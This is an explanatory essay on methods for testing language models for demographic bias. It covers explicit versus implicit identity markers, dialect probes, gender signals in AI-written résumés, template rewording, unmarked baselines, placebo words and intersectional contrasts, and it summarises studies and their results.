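The researchers prompted a language model to suggest decisions that someone might hand over to AI, and to write a paragraph-long template for each. The decisions ranged from granting parole and approving a mortgage to going on a date. They reviewed 96 templates by hand and kept 70. In all 70, "yes" was the better outcome for the person described.

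In the explicit version, each prompt stated one of nine ages from 20 to 100, one of three genders (male, female or non-binary) and one of five races (white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or Native American). Filling 70 templates with every combination produced 9,450 prompts. The implicit version also gave the age as a number, but replaced the words for race and gender with a name and matching pronouns.

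Instead of collecting answers, the researchers recorded the probability that the model assigned to "yes" as its next word. This avoids the random variation that comes from sampling answers. They then converted the probability p into log odds, also called a logit:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

Converting to logits matters because many of the templates tended to produce a "yes". If a model already approves someone with a probability of 95%, the probability can't rise much further, so favourable treatment is hard to see. On the logit scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 95% to about 98% both count as an increase of 1.0.

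To separate the effects of age, gender and race, the team fitted a mixed-effects model:

y = Xβ + Zu + ε

The vector y contains the logits, and X records the age, gender and race in each prompt. The coefficients β, which the researchers call "discrimination scores", give the average effect of each attribute over all the decisions, compared with a white man aged 60. A score of zero means no discrimination. Z records which decision each prompt is about, and u lets both the overall tendency to answer "yes" and the effect of each attribute vary between decisions. For example, being older might count against someone more in a job offer than in a visa application. The last term, ε, is the unexplained remainder. Because every template appeared with every combination of attributes, averaging the differences within templates gave almost the same estimates.

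With explicit labels, Claude 2.0 favoured women over men, non-binary people over men, and every other racial group over white people. It was less favourable to people over 60 than to younger people. When names replaced the labels, the racial effects were much smaller, and the effect for Black names was no longer statistically significant. The age penalty remained, as expected, since both versions stated age as a number. Rewriting the templates in six other styles changed the size of the effects but mostly not their direction.

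The smaller effect of race in the implicit prompts may mean that the model responds less to race when it is not stated, but it could also mean that the names signalled race weakly. The first explanation would fit the speculation by Tamkin and colleagues that training examples meant to counter racism and sexism had taught the model to favour certain groups in general, since an explicit label would be the surest way to trigger that tendency. The second is plausible because one of the Black men's names in the test was Jalen Washington, and Gaddis gives Jalen as an example of a name that people less readily perceive as Black, though the surname may make up for it. The comparison for gender is weaker still, because the implicit prompts contained pronouns, which state gender openly.

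The way the team filled the templates was also flawed, because it could have introduced small differences in wording along with the markers. A language model inserted the labels and tidied the grammar, and for names it rewrote the whole question. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, rebuilt 65 of the scenarios with strict templates, so that only the labels and the necessary grammar changed. They crossed two genders with four races, giving 520 prompts.

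Explicit labels still affected both models tested, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Both favoured Black people, and Qwen also favoured women. Both still favoured Black people when told to ignore race and gender. Similar instructions had worked much better on Claude 2.0, reducing its average discrimination score to about 0.15.

*Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch. It also found that both models tended to favour younger people, women and people with an African-American background when the prompt explicitly stated these attributes. The largest gender effect among ordinary requests came from GPT-3.5 in Dutch, where changing "male" to "female" raised the probability of "yes" by an average of 10.61%. The effects varied between models and languages, and between explicit and implicit prompts, so a result for one marker in English does not reliably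 predict results for other markers or languages.

### Affiliations and dialects

An affiliation can signal identities that names usually don't, such as sexual orientation or disability. On a résumé, it might be a professional association, a scholarship or volunteer work. Tamkin and colleagues mention extracurricular activities and zip codes among the indirect ways discrimination can occur.

An affiliation that signals an applicant's identity also gives other information about them. If one résumé lists "Treasurer, Black Nurses' Association" and the other lists nothing, the first applicant has more experience. Giving the second applicant the same post in a general nurses' association removes that difference, but the two organisations may still suggest different interests or political views. A model trained to avoid overt bias will probably recognise the word "Black" in the organisation's name.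 It may be less likely to react to a name without such a word, but the tester can't be sure that the model detected the signal.

*ImplicitBBQ* (2026) tests similar indirect cues. It builds on BBQ, an older set of questions that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes, both when the text leaves the answer open and when it gives enough evidence to settle it. Models that avoided stereotyped answers when the text named a group gave more of them when characteristic cues conveyed the same identity. The cues still pushed answers towards stereotypes when the text contained the evidence needed to answer correctly. The three closed-source models were an exception, scoring nearly the same with labels and cues. The gap between overt and indirect bias is therefore common among the open models tested, but developers can evidently build models without a visible gap.

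Dialect can suggest a person's race even when the prompt states no facts about them. The best-known experiment, *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect* (Hofmann et al., *Nature*, 2024), adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners judge recordings of one speaker using two languages or dialects and believe they are hearing two people. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English or Standard American English and, without mentioning race, asked about the person who would say such a thing.

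The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives and less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials, they were more likely to convict those speakers and to sentence them to death. Yet when the researchers asked directly about Black people, the more recent models, including GPT-4, gave much more positive descriptions. Training with human feedback had made those descriptions more favourable without removing the prejudice against the dialect, which a probe with explicit labels would have missed.

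Dialect probes gain this sensitivity but lose some control. Rewriting a sentence in another dialect can change its verbs, spelling and rhythm, so the two versions are no longer a strict counterfactual pair. Readers may also associate the dialect with informality, a region or less schooling. Hofmann and colleagues matched the meaning of some of their texts, which rules out differences in content but not these associations. Adding a second dialect, or a version in standard English with spelling mistakes, can help a tester tell whether the model is reacting to African American English in particular.

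*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) directly compares dialects with labels. Its prompts signal to two open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, that a user is Black, Singaporean or white, either through dialect or by stating the user's identity. The experiment covers four sensitive topics: gender, race, religion and politics. The 48 combinations produced more than 24,000 responses, or about 500 each. Because every identity appears with both kinds of signal, the researchers can calculate a gap for dialect and a gap for labels from otherwise similar prompts. The Singaporean profile helps show whether a model reacts to all unfamiliar English, because such a model would treat those users differently too. However, the experiment tests how models write for users, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked models to judge someone, and a model could write equally well for two users but still favour one of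 them for a job.

### Gender signals in AI-written résumés

Wording can reveal identity in standard English too, as a group led from Bocconi University found when it studied AI-written résumés. The plan, registered before the study began (Elass, 2024, *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination*), was to tell a model that a job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender, and then have models write and screen the résumés. A draft paper of the same title (Elass, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiments as inspired by classical correspondence studies.

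The finished paper, *Automating Inequality?*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 16 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026), the main experiment generated 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations with six models. If divided evenly, that is 60 résumés per model per occupation. Antipov's *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* (2026) lists the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT 5.4, xAI's Grok 4.1, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek 3.2.

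The models more often described women as friendly, helpful to colleagues and willing to take on extra duties, qualities that rarely lead to promotion. The researchers then removed names, pronouns and other direct references to gender and trained a separate program to guess which gender each résumé was for. It was right 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing when both genders are equally common. Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* recommends a common remedy for unfair treatment, masking demographic information. Masking removes the overt marker, but in these résumés the program could still infer the applicant's gender from the remaining wording most of the time.

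The models gave women's and men's résumés almost the same average score across all occupations. But women scored about 2.7% lower than men in occupations where women hold less than 10% of the jobs, and higher by about the same amount where women hold more than 80%. These differences are small, but screening with a cut-off score can magnify them. In a simulation of hiring for the most male-dominated occupations, women were 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to pass the first screen.

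Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who commented on the study in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks the opposite gaps explain why earlier studies disagreed. A study that covers mostly male-dominated jobs will find a bias against women, one that covers mostly female-dominated jobs will find a bias against men, and a balanced one may find nothing. He recommends auditing each occupation separately. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa (2026) give him some support from a different labour market. They constructed more than 14,000 CVs typical of Mexico and changed only the candidate's name and stated gender. CVs for truck driving jobs scored higher when they presented the candidate as a man, and CVs for nursing or primary school teaching jobs scored higher when they presented the candidate as a woman.

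The Bocconi team also separated the two sources of the gap. In an ordinary identity probe, changing only the stated gender on a résumé changed its score. The wording the models had chosen when they wrote the résumés also affected the scores, so a test of only the screening step with identical résumés would miss the disadvantage from the writing step. Adding detail about education and experience made the women's and men's résumés more alike, but the models still scored them differently. Asking the models for gender neutrality had little effect, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%.

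Salary recommendations provide the clearest comparison between labels and names. When the prompt stated the applicant's gender, the models recommended 1.6% less for women on average, or about $79 on a monthly salary of $5,000. Antipov reports that when male and female names replaced the stated gender, five of the six models still recommended less for women in occupations with a large pay gap, but GPT 5.4 recommended more.

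If GPT 5.4 had followed the general pattern when the prompt stated gender, weak name signals could not explain the reversal. Uncertainty about whether a name is a woman's shrinks a gap but doesn't reverse it unless the model misreads the gender of most of the names. Either the names carried information besides gender, or the model responded differently to being told someone's gender than to inferring it. Moreno-Okuno and Zamilpa's experiment could not have revealed such a difference, because it always changed the name and the stated gender together. Testing the two markers separately can reveal it. Ordinary résumés include a name but seldom state a gender, so the result for names is the better guide to how applicants will fare with screening software.

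## Testing the template: rewording, unmarked baselines and placebo words

Both prompts in a counterfactual pair have the same wording apart from the marker, so the shared wording alone cannot create a gap between them. But it can affect how strongly a model responds to the marker. If replacing one ordinary phrase with another removes or reverses the gap, a test with a single template provides little evidence of how the model behaves in general.

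### Rewording published templates

In 2022, two research teams measured how much wording matters, using models that are now obsolete. Seshadri and colleagues, who had reversed a gender gap by switching to the passive voice, rewrote 14 published templates by hand. They changed tenses and punctuation, swapped active and passive voice, substituted synonyms or added phrases that didn't change the main content. A small group of language-technology experts voted on which versions to keep, leaving 90 across four tasks: 40 for sentiment analysis, 43 for toxicity detection, 3 for natural language inference and 4 for filling in a hidden word. The team tested them all on versions of RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019.

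Rewording the templates changed measured bias by anywhere from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. The 81% comes from natural language inference, where the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the correct answer, "neutral", for female and male words. The gap was 0.037 with the original template and averaged 0.007 over the three rewordings, with a standard deviation of 0.058. The rewordings must therefore have produced gaps in opposite directions that largely cancelled out, and the model was no less sensitive to gender than before.

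The 162% comes from the hidden-word task. The template was "[TARGET] is [ATTRIBUTE]", with a gendered word as the target and a personality trait as the attribute. The researchers counted how many traits the model associated more with men than with women, after correcting for how readily it predicts each gendered word regardless of the trait.

| Wording | Positive traits linked more to men | Negative traits linked more to men |
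|---|---|---|
| "is" (original) | 21.7% | 21.1% |
| "was" | 66.5% | 71.0% |
| "can be described as" | 6.1% | 2.7% |
| Average of four rewordings | 52.5% | 55.3% |

The share of negative traits linked to men rose from 21.1% to 55.3%, which is the 162% increase. Equal treatment would put the share near 50%, so on average the rewordings brought the model closer to parity. The differences between individual wordings are more troubling, because a change of tense moved most traits from women to men. However, positive and negative traits moved together, and the shares linked to men were within 5 percentage points of each other in each of the three wordings listed. A test of whether the model portrays one gender more negatively would therefore have given much steadier results than a test of which gender it links to traits in general.

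In toxicity detection, rewording the templates reduced the total difference in false-positive rates between groups by 25% but raised the total for false-negative rates by 127%. One template supplied about 72,000 of the 75,700 original sentences, so it dominates both totals. With another template, false-positive rates differed more between groups in the original wording (3.71 against 1.91 for false negatives), but false-negative rates differed more after rewording (3.42 against 1.66 for false positives).

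The sentiment results were steadier. The researchers took seven templates from the Equity Evaluation Corpus, including the one about a heartbreaking conversation. Six originally showed significantly more positive scores for men, and the seventh showed no significant difference. Of the 40 rewordings, 13 changed the result. Nine removed a significant gap, three introduced one, and one reversed the gap's direction, which would have led a tester to the opposite conclusion. The other twelve changes are weak evidence of instability, because a gap can gain or lose significance by moving slightly across a threshold.

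In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) asked whether wording affects which of several models looks least biased. They rebuilt two benchmarks, including Winogender, whose bias score is the share of sentence pairs in which the model's answer changes when "he" becomes "she". They replaced words with near-synonyms, added adjectives such as "cruel" or "wise", or inserted clauses such as "who just returned from the beach".

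| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA small | UnifiedQA base | UnifiedQA large | Longformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 16.7% | 15.4% | 9.2% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 17.9% | 15.8% | 12.1% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5% | 5.5% | 14.8% | 23.5% | 10.1% |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.0% | 15.8% | 8.8% |

Substituting synonyms changed the results little, with increases of between one and seven pairs per model out of 240. Adding clauses had a larger effect. The largest UnifiedQA model looked slightly less biased than the base version in the original test, but much more biased once a clause followed the occupation, so a company choosing the less biased of the two would have picked a different model depending on the test. Selvam and colleagues point out that a model may tend to link "she" to the nearest person, or "he" to the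 object of a particular verb. Longer sentences change those distances, and the benchmark counts the result as bias about occupations.

Their other benchmark, BiasNLI, contains about two million sentence pairs built from the template that Seshadri and colleagues also used. The score is the percentage of "neutral" answers, and a higher score means less bias. When the team changed sentences like "The doctor bought a bagel" to "The doctor did not buy a bagel", the score of an older model based on ELMo fell from 41.6% to 13.4%. The score of a version of RoBERTa rose from 15.3% to 20.0%, which put it ahead of the ELMo model.

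Part of this instability comes from the scoring. BiasNLI counts every answer other than "neutral" as bias, without comparing women with men. A model that misreads negated sentences will look more biased even if it misreads them equally often for both genders. Errors that affect both prompts equally cancel out in a paired difference.

### Rewording tests on newer models

Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that rewording still affects newer models, though it changes individual answers more than averages. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tested five reward models, which developers use to score answers while training other models. Each model chose between a stereotyped continuation of a text and one that contradicted the stereotype. Switching to a second template changed 13% to 23% of individual choices, but the gender, profession and race bias scores kept their direction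 wherever they differed from zero.

*Is Your Model Fairly Certain?* (2025) found that rewording had an even smaller effect on fairness scores, based on 26 pairs of nearly identical sentences in its own test set. The wording affected the model's answers, but often by a similar amount for both genders, so measured fairness hardly changed. That is how a paired comparison should work, although 26 pairs is a small sample.

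Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, ran a more systematic test. They divided a prompt into an opening line, instructions about the answer format and a closing line, then wrote three versions of each part and ordered the parts in two ways. They ran the resulting 54 variants on three open models. The measured bias varied between variants, but it varied less when the prompt told the model to reason step by step, and fewer variants were then needed for a reliable estimate. The variants reworded only the text around the question, so the test did not measure the effect of rewording the description of the person.

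When the models had to choose between two people, step-by-step reasoning made their preferences more consistent but also stronger, so the results were not fairer.

The same researchers compared two question formats, and changing the format made a much bigger difference than rewording. They asked the model either about one person at a time ("Should the school hire Mary?") or to choose between two people ("Who should be hired?", with Mary and James as the options). In scenarios where being chosen is an advantage, Llama 3.1 70B approved women and men at almost the same rate when asked about them separately, but picked the woman nearly nine times out of ten when it had to choose. The two formats gave similar results when the prompt contained enough information to settle the answer.

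An identity probe normally puts one person in each prompt, so it could miss this kind of preference. That format is still right for software that scores each application separately. If the software picks one candidate from a shortlist, the template should present a shortlist too, with the order of the candidates swapped in half the runs.

Framing can also change the result by making the purpose of the test obvious. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair. One prompt began "The word that immediately comes to mind" and another "The gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind". Mentioning gender or adding an explicit instruction moved the models away from "he" and towards "they". Most models averaged about 0.5 on a scale from 0 (no change in the mix of pronouns) to 1 (complete change).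 Making gender more prominent in two published benchmarks shifted the bias scores significantly and sometimes changed their direction.

These results show that a template that resembles a bias test can produce more neutral answers than ordinary text would. They do not show that harmless rewording reverses a bias score, because asking for a gendered pronoun is a different request from asking for a word. Gao and Kreiss do not conclude that the models know they are being tested. A model could simply have learned that neutral answers tend to follow such wording.

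Developers may also have trained models on the published benchmarks, in which case a model could behave well with the familiar wording and worse with any other. Wongso, Muhammad and colleagues (2026) checked for this in *Seeing Is Locating* by testing four versions of a template on two closed models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The prompts asked for ratings of places, including the average intelligence of residents. They found little sign that the models were less biased with the original wording. Their test concerned locations, so a tester who reuses a published identity template should still repeat the check.

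### Treating the wording as a source of variance

These studies suggest a simple rule: write many versions of each template, and treat the wording as something that varies, like the choice of names. The mathematics extends the standard error of the mean gap. Suppose a test covers n scenarios, such as a loan application or a request for parole. Each has k wordings, and the tester runs each counterfactual pair m times. If σ_S² is the variance of the gap between scenarios, σ_W² the variance between wordings of one scenario, and σ_R² the variance between runs of one wording, then

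SE² = σ_S²/n + σ_W²/(nk) + σ_R²/(nkm)

More runs reduce only the last term. More wordings reduce the last two, and more scenarios reduce all three. In the earlier example with 50 templates, the differences had a variance of 45, of which 32 came from random variation between runs and 13 from the templates. Suppose that the 13 consists of 4 between scenarios and 9 between wordings. A tester who can afford 250 pairs then has these options:

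| Design | Standard error of the mean gap |
|---|---|
| 50 scenarios, 1 wording each, 5 runs | 0.62 points |
| 50 scenarios, 5 wordings each, 1 run | 0.49 points |
| 250 scenarios, 1 wording each, 1 run | 0.42 points |

A new wording always helps at least as much as another run of an old one, because it also samples the random variation again. New scenarios help most but take more work to write. Some repeated runs are still useful for estimating σ_R² and how many flips occur by chance.

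The formula also shows why generating a huge number of sentences from one template gives little protection against the effects of its wording. In the natural language inference test, the standard deviation between wordings was 17.1 points, so the average of three rewordings has a standard error of 17.1 / √3, or about 10 points, even if each wording is filled with two million combinations of words.

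Selvam and colleagues found a similar problem with word lists. They rebuilt BiasNLI 100 times, each time with a random tenth of its 164 occupations. Three of the five models had scores that overlapped so much that their order depended on which occupations were sampled. Larger samples of occupations gave steadier scores.

Both prompts in a pair must use the same rewording of the template, and no rewording may change the right answer. Testers should fix the list of rewordings before looking at any scores, because with 40 to choose from, it is easy to find one that shows a bias or one that hides it. Publishing the share of rewordings that favour each group, alongside the mean gap, lets readers see whether the gap runs in the same direction across wordings. Testers should report results from different tasks separately, such as scoring one applicant and choosing between two, because an average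 across tasks doesn't describe either one.

### Why templates that say "White" can mislead

Averaging over wordings removes only the effects that differ between them. If every wording states the person's race, the average still includes whatever effect stating it has. Kohankhaki and colleagues found signs that this effect can be large and differ between groups.

The study used three sets of templates, filled with terms for six groups: African American, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic, Pacific Islander and White. A program then labeled each sentence negative, neutral or positive.

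| Template set | Example | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "It was a splendid show of ___ heritage" | 3,300 |
| NS-Prompts | "A ___ cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics" | 48,840 |
| Regard | "___ was a pimp" | 5,555 |

The Amazon set has equal numbers of negative, neutral and positive sentences. NS-Prompts consists of job descriptions from Wikipedia, so every sentence is neutral and any other label is a mistake.

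In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned models from the RoBERTa, OPT, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on 11,855 sentences with sentiment labels. For each group, they calculated two false-positive-rate gaps, one for wrong negative labels and one for wrong positive labels.

On the Amazon templates, most models wrongly labelled sentences about White people negative significantly more often than average, and every model wrongly labelled them positive less often. On NS-Prompts, the RoBERTa and Llama 2 models also wrongly labelled these sentences negative more often than average, while the other models were close to average. Every model again wrongly labelled them positive less often. The Regard templates showed smaller gaps in the same directions for many models. Sentences about African Americans often showed a similar pattern.

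Across the fine-tuned models and template sets, the White group had either the highest or the lowest gap in 58% of cases for wrong negative labels and in every case for wrong positive labels. If the six groups were interchangeable, this would happen about 33% of the time. The distance between the highest and lowest groups varied widely between models, averaging 20.7 percentage points for wrong negative labels in Llama 2 13B and 2.0 points in the newer Llama 3 8B.

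Fine-tuning might have caused the pattern, so the researchers repeated the Amazon test by prompting six models to name the sentiment. They tried prompts with no examples, with nine labelled examples and, for every model except OPT, with step-by-step reasoning. The models were less accurate overall and the results were noisier, but in most settings the models again wrongly labelled sentences about White and African American people negative more often and positive less often.

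A tester who took these results at face value would conclude that the models are prejudiced against white people. Training against racism could explain such a bias in a chat model, as Tamkin and colleagues speculated about Claude 2.0, but not in OPT or the base version of Llama 2, which had not had that training.

Kohankhaki and colleagues instead suggest markedness, the habit of naming an identity when it departs from an assumed default and leaving the default unnamed. Writers in the United States tend to say "CEO" for a man and "female CEO" for a woman, and they mention race more often for people who are not white. Language models learn from such text, where "a Black president" is a familiar phrase and "a White president" is an odd one. A template that treats the two phrases as equivalent is therefore comparing common wording with unusual wording.

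The hypothesis predicts the same pattern for other default groups, and the researchers tested this with the Amazon templates for sexuality and gender. Sentences that described someone as heterosexual received more wrong negative labels and fewer wrong positive ones, and the differences were often significant. Sentences that described someone as male showed the same tendency, but fewer of the differences were significant. Prejudice against white people specifically would not explain the results for heterosexuals and men.

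The hypothesis explains why an unfamiliar phrase would cause more mistakes, but not why those mistakes would be negative. They may be negative because people mostly write "white" or "heterosexual" when discussing conflict or inequality, so the words carry the tone of those discussions. Markedness also doesn't account for the similar gaps for African Americans, whose race writers often do name. Those gaps could reflect an ordinary prejudice that happens to produce the same scores.

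Judging by the number of sentences per group, the templates used one term for White, two for African American and three for American Indian. The result for white people therefore seems to depend on the single word "White", which is also the name of a colour.

Kohankhaki and colleagues write that proving the hypothesis would probably require training a language model from scratch on text that marks every group consistently, then repeating the same probes. If markedness is the cause, the gaps for White, heterosexual and male should shrink. Rewriting enough training text and the computing time would be very expensive, so they left the experiment for future work. A small model trained on two versions of the same text would be a cheaper partial test.

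Markedness, though unproved, is a third possible reason why Claude 2.0 showed smaller racial effects with names than with labels, along with weak name signals and trained caution about labels. A name like Emily can suggest that someone is white without the unusual step of stating it.

### Comparing with an unmarked baseline

Testers can add a prompt with no marker to check whether a model reacts to the mention of race itself. They compare "a CEO" with both "a White CEO" and "a Black CEO". If both markers lower the score by a similar amount, the model is reacting mainly to the mention of race. A test with only the two marked versions would show a small gap between them and miss that reaction.

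Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) used a baseline of this kind in *Investigating Intersectional Bias in Large Language Models using Confidence Disparities*. Their test set, WinoIdentity, adds words such as "White", "disabled" or "rich" to an occupation in the WinoBias sentences. They measured confidence as the probability the model gives to the right occupation minus the probability it gives to the wrong one. They expected words for default groups to have little effect, but "White" and "cisgender" also lowered confidence, though by less than words for disadvantaged groups did. Pythia, whose confidence was already low, was the only exception among the five models.

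The difficulty with the baseline is deciding whom it describes. A model may read "a CEO" as probably white and male, but not certainly, so the unmarked score reflects a mix of groups. Suppose a program would give an applicant 60 points if it took the person to be white and 50 if it took the person to be Black. It treats an unmarked applicant as 70% likely to be white and 30% likely to be Black, which gives 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 = 57 points. Suppose also that any mention of race costs 3 points. The tester will see these scores:

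| Prompt | Score | Difference from the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| "an applicant" | 57 | 0 |
| "a white applicant" | 57 | 0 |
| "a Black applicant" | 47 | −10 |

The white applicant gains 3 points because their race is no longer uncertain, and loses 3 because the prompt mentions race at all. These effects cancel, so the scores make it look as if mentioning race has no effect and only the Black applicant is penalised. A second program could produce the same three scores by treating every unmarked applicant as white and not reacting to the mention of race. A tester can't use the baseline to tell the two programs apart without knowing how each treats unmarked applicants.

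Kohankhaki and colleagues note that a tester would need detailed knowledge of the training data to know which groups a model treats as the default, and that unmarked text is unlikely to represent those groups alone. A tester could ask the model to guess the applicant's race from the unmarked prompt, but that guess may not match the assumption behind the model's score.

They also suggest putting a neutral placeholder, such as the literal text "[RACE]", in the marker's position. This keeps the sentence structure the same, but a bracketed word in capitals is itself unusual. Another option is to abandon inserted labels and use real texts whose authors or subjects have stated their identity elsewhere. Kohankhaki and colleagues report that such studies did not show the strange pattern for white people. However, these texts are not exactly paired, because texts by different people differ in many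 other ways.

The unmarked baseline is still worth including because it is often the prompt closest to ordinary use. It shows how far a labelled prompt departs from the system's usual input, though it doesn't explain the departure.

### Placebo words

Adding any adjective makes a sentence longer and can change the model's output. A placebo modifier, which is a non-demographic word put in the marker's position, shows how much of a change comes from simply adding a word.

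*Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes such a test in ComFair, a large benchmark that adds further identity markers to existing fairness questions. One question describes a college counsellor advising a man and a woman and asks who wants to study science or engineering. The researchers inserted "White", "Black" or "standing" in the same position in the same questions and recorded the change in F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1.

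| Model | White | Black | "Standing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Chat | +0.065 | +0.174 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Reasoner | +0.034 | +0.118 | −0.006 |
| GPT-5-mini | +0.016 | +0.201 | −0.036 |
| Qwen3-235B | +0.011 | +0.016 | +0.022 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.002 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| Mean | +0.025 | +0.102 | −0.008 |

On average, "Black" moved the score far more than "standing" did, so merely adding a word does not explain the change. However, the two DeepSeek models and GPT-5-mini responded strongly to "Black", while the two Qwen models hardly responded to any of the words. In Qwen3-235B, the placebo had a larger effect than either racial term. Without the placebo, a tester might have reported the model's change of 0.016 for "Black" as a small racial effect.

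The evidence for "White" is weaker. Its average change of 0.025 is smaller than the placebo's change of 0.036 in GPT-5-mini. Since the researchers used only one placebo word, we can't tell whether "standing" is typical. The word describes what a person is doing rather than who they are, and it may sound odd in some scenes.

Khan and colleagues used nine placebo words: "confused", "unfocused", "relaxed", "focused", "unperturbed", "regular", "usual", "routine" and "normal". The table shows the average confidence of two models on sentences where the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to. The disability words include "able-bodied" and "neurotypical" as well as "disabled" and "neurodivergent".

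| Word added to the occupation | Llama 3, "he" | Llama 3, "she" | Mistral, "he" | Mistral, "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.845 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.600 |
| Placebo words | 0.502 | 0.450 | 0.467 | 0.305 |
| Disability words | 0.260 | 0.249 | 0.282 | 0.201 |

Disability words reduced confidence more than the placebos did, but the placebos alone produced a reduction 59% to 74% as large. A tester with only an unmarked baseline would have attributed the whole reduction to disability.

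Khan and colleagues interpret the general fall in confidence as a sign that the models rely more on memorised sentences than on reasoning. The scoring method offers a simpler explanation for at least part of the fall. Each prompt ends with a phrase like "The pronoun 'her' refers to the", and the score depends on the probability that the next word is the occupation. If the sentence mentions "the disabled nurse", the model may give "disabled" a high probability as the next word, which leaves less for "nurse". This would lower the score after any adjective, even when the model resolves the pronoun correctly. Llama 3's results fit this explanation. When the researchers added demographic words to the correct occupation, its average confidence fell from 0.81 to 0.26, but its accuracy fell only from 96.9% to 93.7%.

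The placebos should produce the same side effect as the demographic words, which makes them a better comparison than the unmarked sentence. Khan and colleagues also used the placebos to argue that demographic words affect "he" and "she" unequally while other words do not. Their main comparison does not establish this, because it uses two different calculations. For the demographic words, they took the largest difference between any two subgroups, such as disabled men and neurotypical women. For the placebos, they averaged the differences between "he" and "she". The largest of many differences will usually exceed an average, whatever the words mean.

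The averages in the table allow a more equal comparison and show the opposite pattern. The gap between "he" and "she" is smaller with disability words (0.011 in Llama 3 and 0.081 in Mistral) than with placebos (0.052 and 0.162). Gaps in opposite directions for different words can cancel out in an average, so this does not show that the models treat disabled men and women alike. A fair test would apply the same calculation to both lists, with the same number of words in each.

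Placebos have another limit, which follows from simple algebra. Let f(a) and f(b) be the scores with two identity markers, and f(p) the score with a placebo. Subtracting the placebo from both markers leaves the gap between them unchanged:

(f(a) − f(p)) − (f(b) − f(p)) = f(a) − f(b)

In ComFair, "Black" raised F1 by an average of 0.077 more than "White" did, with or without the placebo adjustment. A single placebo can therefore show whether a marker has a larger effect than an arbitrary word, but it cannot correct a gap between two groups.

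Several placebos can help to judge the gap between two racial markers, because they show how much scores usually differ between words unrelated to race. If the scores for "focused" and "relaxed", or for "usual" and "routine", often differ by 4 points, a 3-point gap between "White" and "Black" is unremarkable. Nine placebos form 36 pairs, and if the racial gap is larger than nearly all of the gaps in those pairs, ordinary differences between words are an unlikely explanation. The comparison works best when the placebos resemble the markers in length, frequency and tone. "Confused" is a poor match for a racial term because it reflects badly on the person's competence.

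Words such as "normal" and "regular" could also be used to test the markedness hypothesis easily. Like "White", they state something that writers usually leave unsaid. If "a regular cartoonist" also received more wrong negative labels than "a cartoonist", the oddity of stating a default would explain part of the gap for white people. If it did not, the gap would have to come from the word "White" itself or the contexts where people use it.

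## Crossing two attributes: why single-attribute tests can miss a bias and how to test for it

Rewordings, baselines and placebo words help a tester judge whether a gap between two markers is real. They don't help when the gap cancels out before anyone measures it. Suppose that a program screens job applications and accepts them at these invented rates:

| | Men | Women | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
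| White applicants | 60% | 70% | 65% |
| Black applicants | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Women and men have the same average acceptance rate, and so do Black and white applicants. A tester who compares one attribute at a time will find no bias. Yet white women are 10 points ahead of white men, and Black women are 10 points behind Black men. The interaction contrast subtracts one gender gap from the other:

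(Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men) = (60 − 70) − (70 − 60) = −20 points

Subtracting the racial gap among men from the racial gap among women also gives −20. The contrast would be zero if gender made the same difference in both racial groups.

*Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb, 2026) uses the established term "fairness gerrymandering" for this kind of failure.

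### Measuring the contrast

The tester fills each template with all four combinations ("a Black woman", "a Black man", "a white woman", "a white man"), calculates the contrast within each template, and averages the results over templates. Anything in the template that shifts all four scores equally cancels out, as in an ordinary counterfactual pair.

The contrast also removes one distortion that affects a simple racial gap. If the unusual word "white" lowers an applicant's score by 3 points regardless of gender, the gap between white women and white men stays the same. The contrast doesn't remove distortions specific to one combination. For example, "Black woman" might be a more familiar phrase in the training data than the other three.

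Using names to signal race can make a test show an interaction that the model doesn't have. Suppose a model penalises Black applicants by 5 points, regardless of gender. If the women's names on the tester's list signal race well enough to produce 80% of that gap, and the men's names only 60%, the measured gaps will be 4 points for women and 3 points for men. The 1-point difference looks like an extra penalty for Black women, but it comes entirely from the choice of names. Asking the model to guess the race associated with each name, and comparing its accuracy for women's and men's names, would expose the problem.

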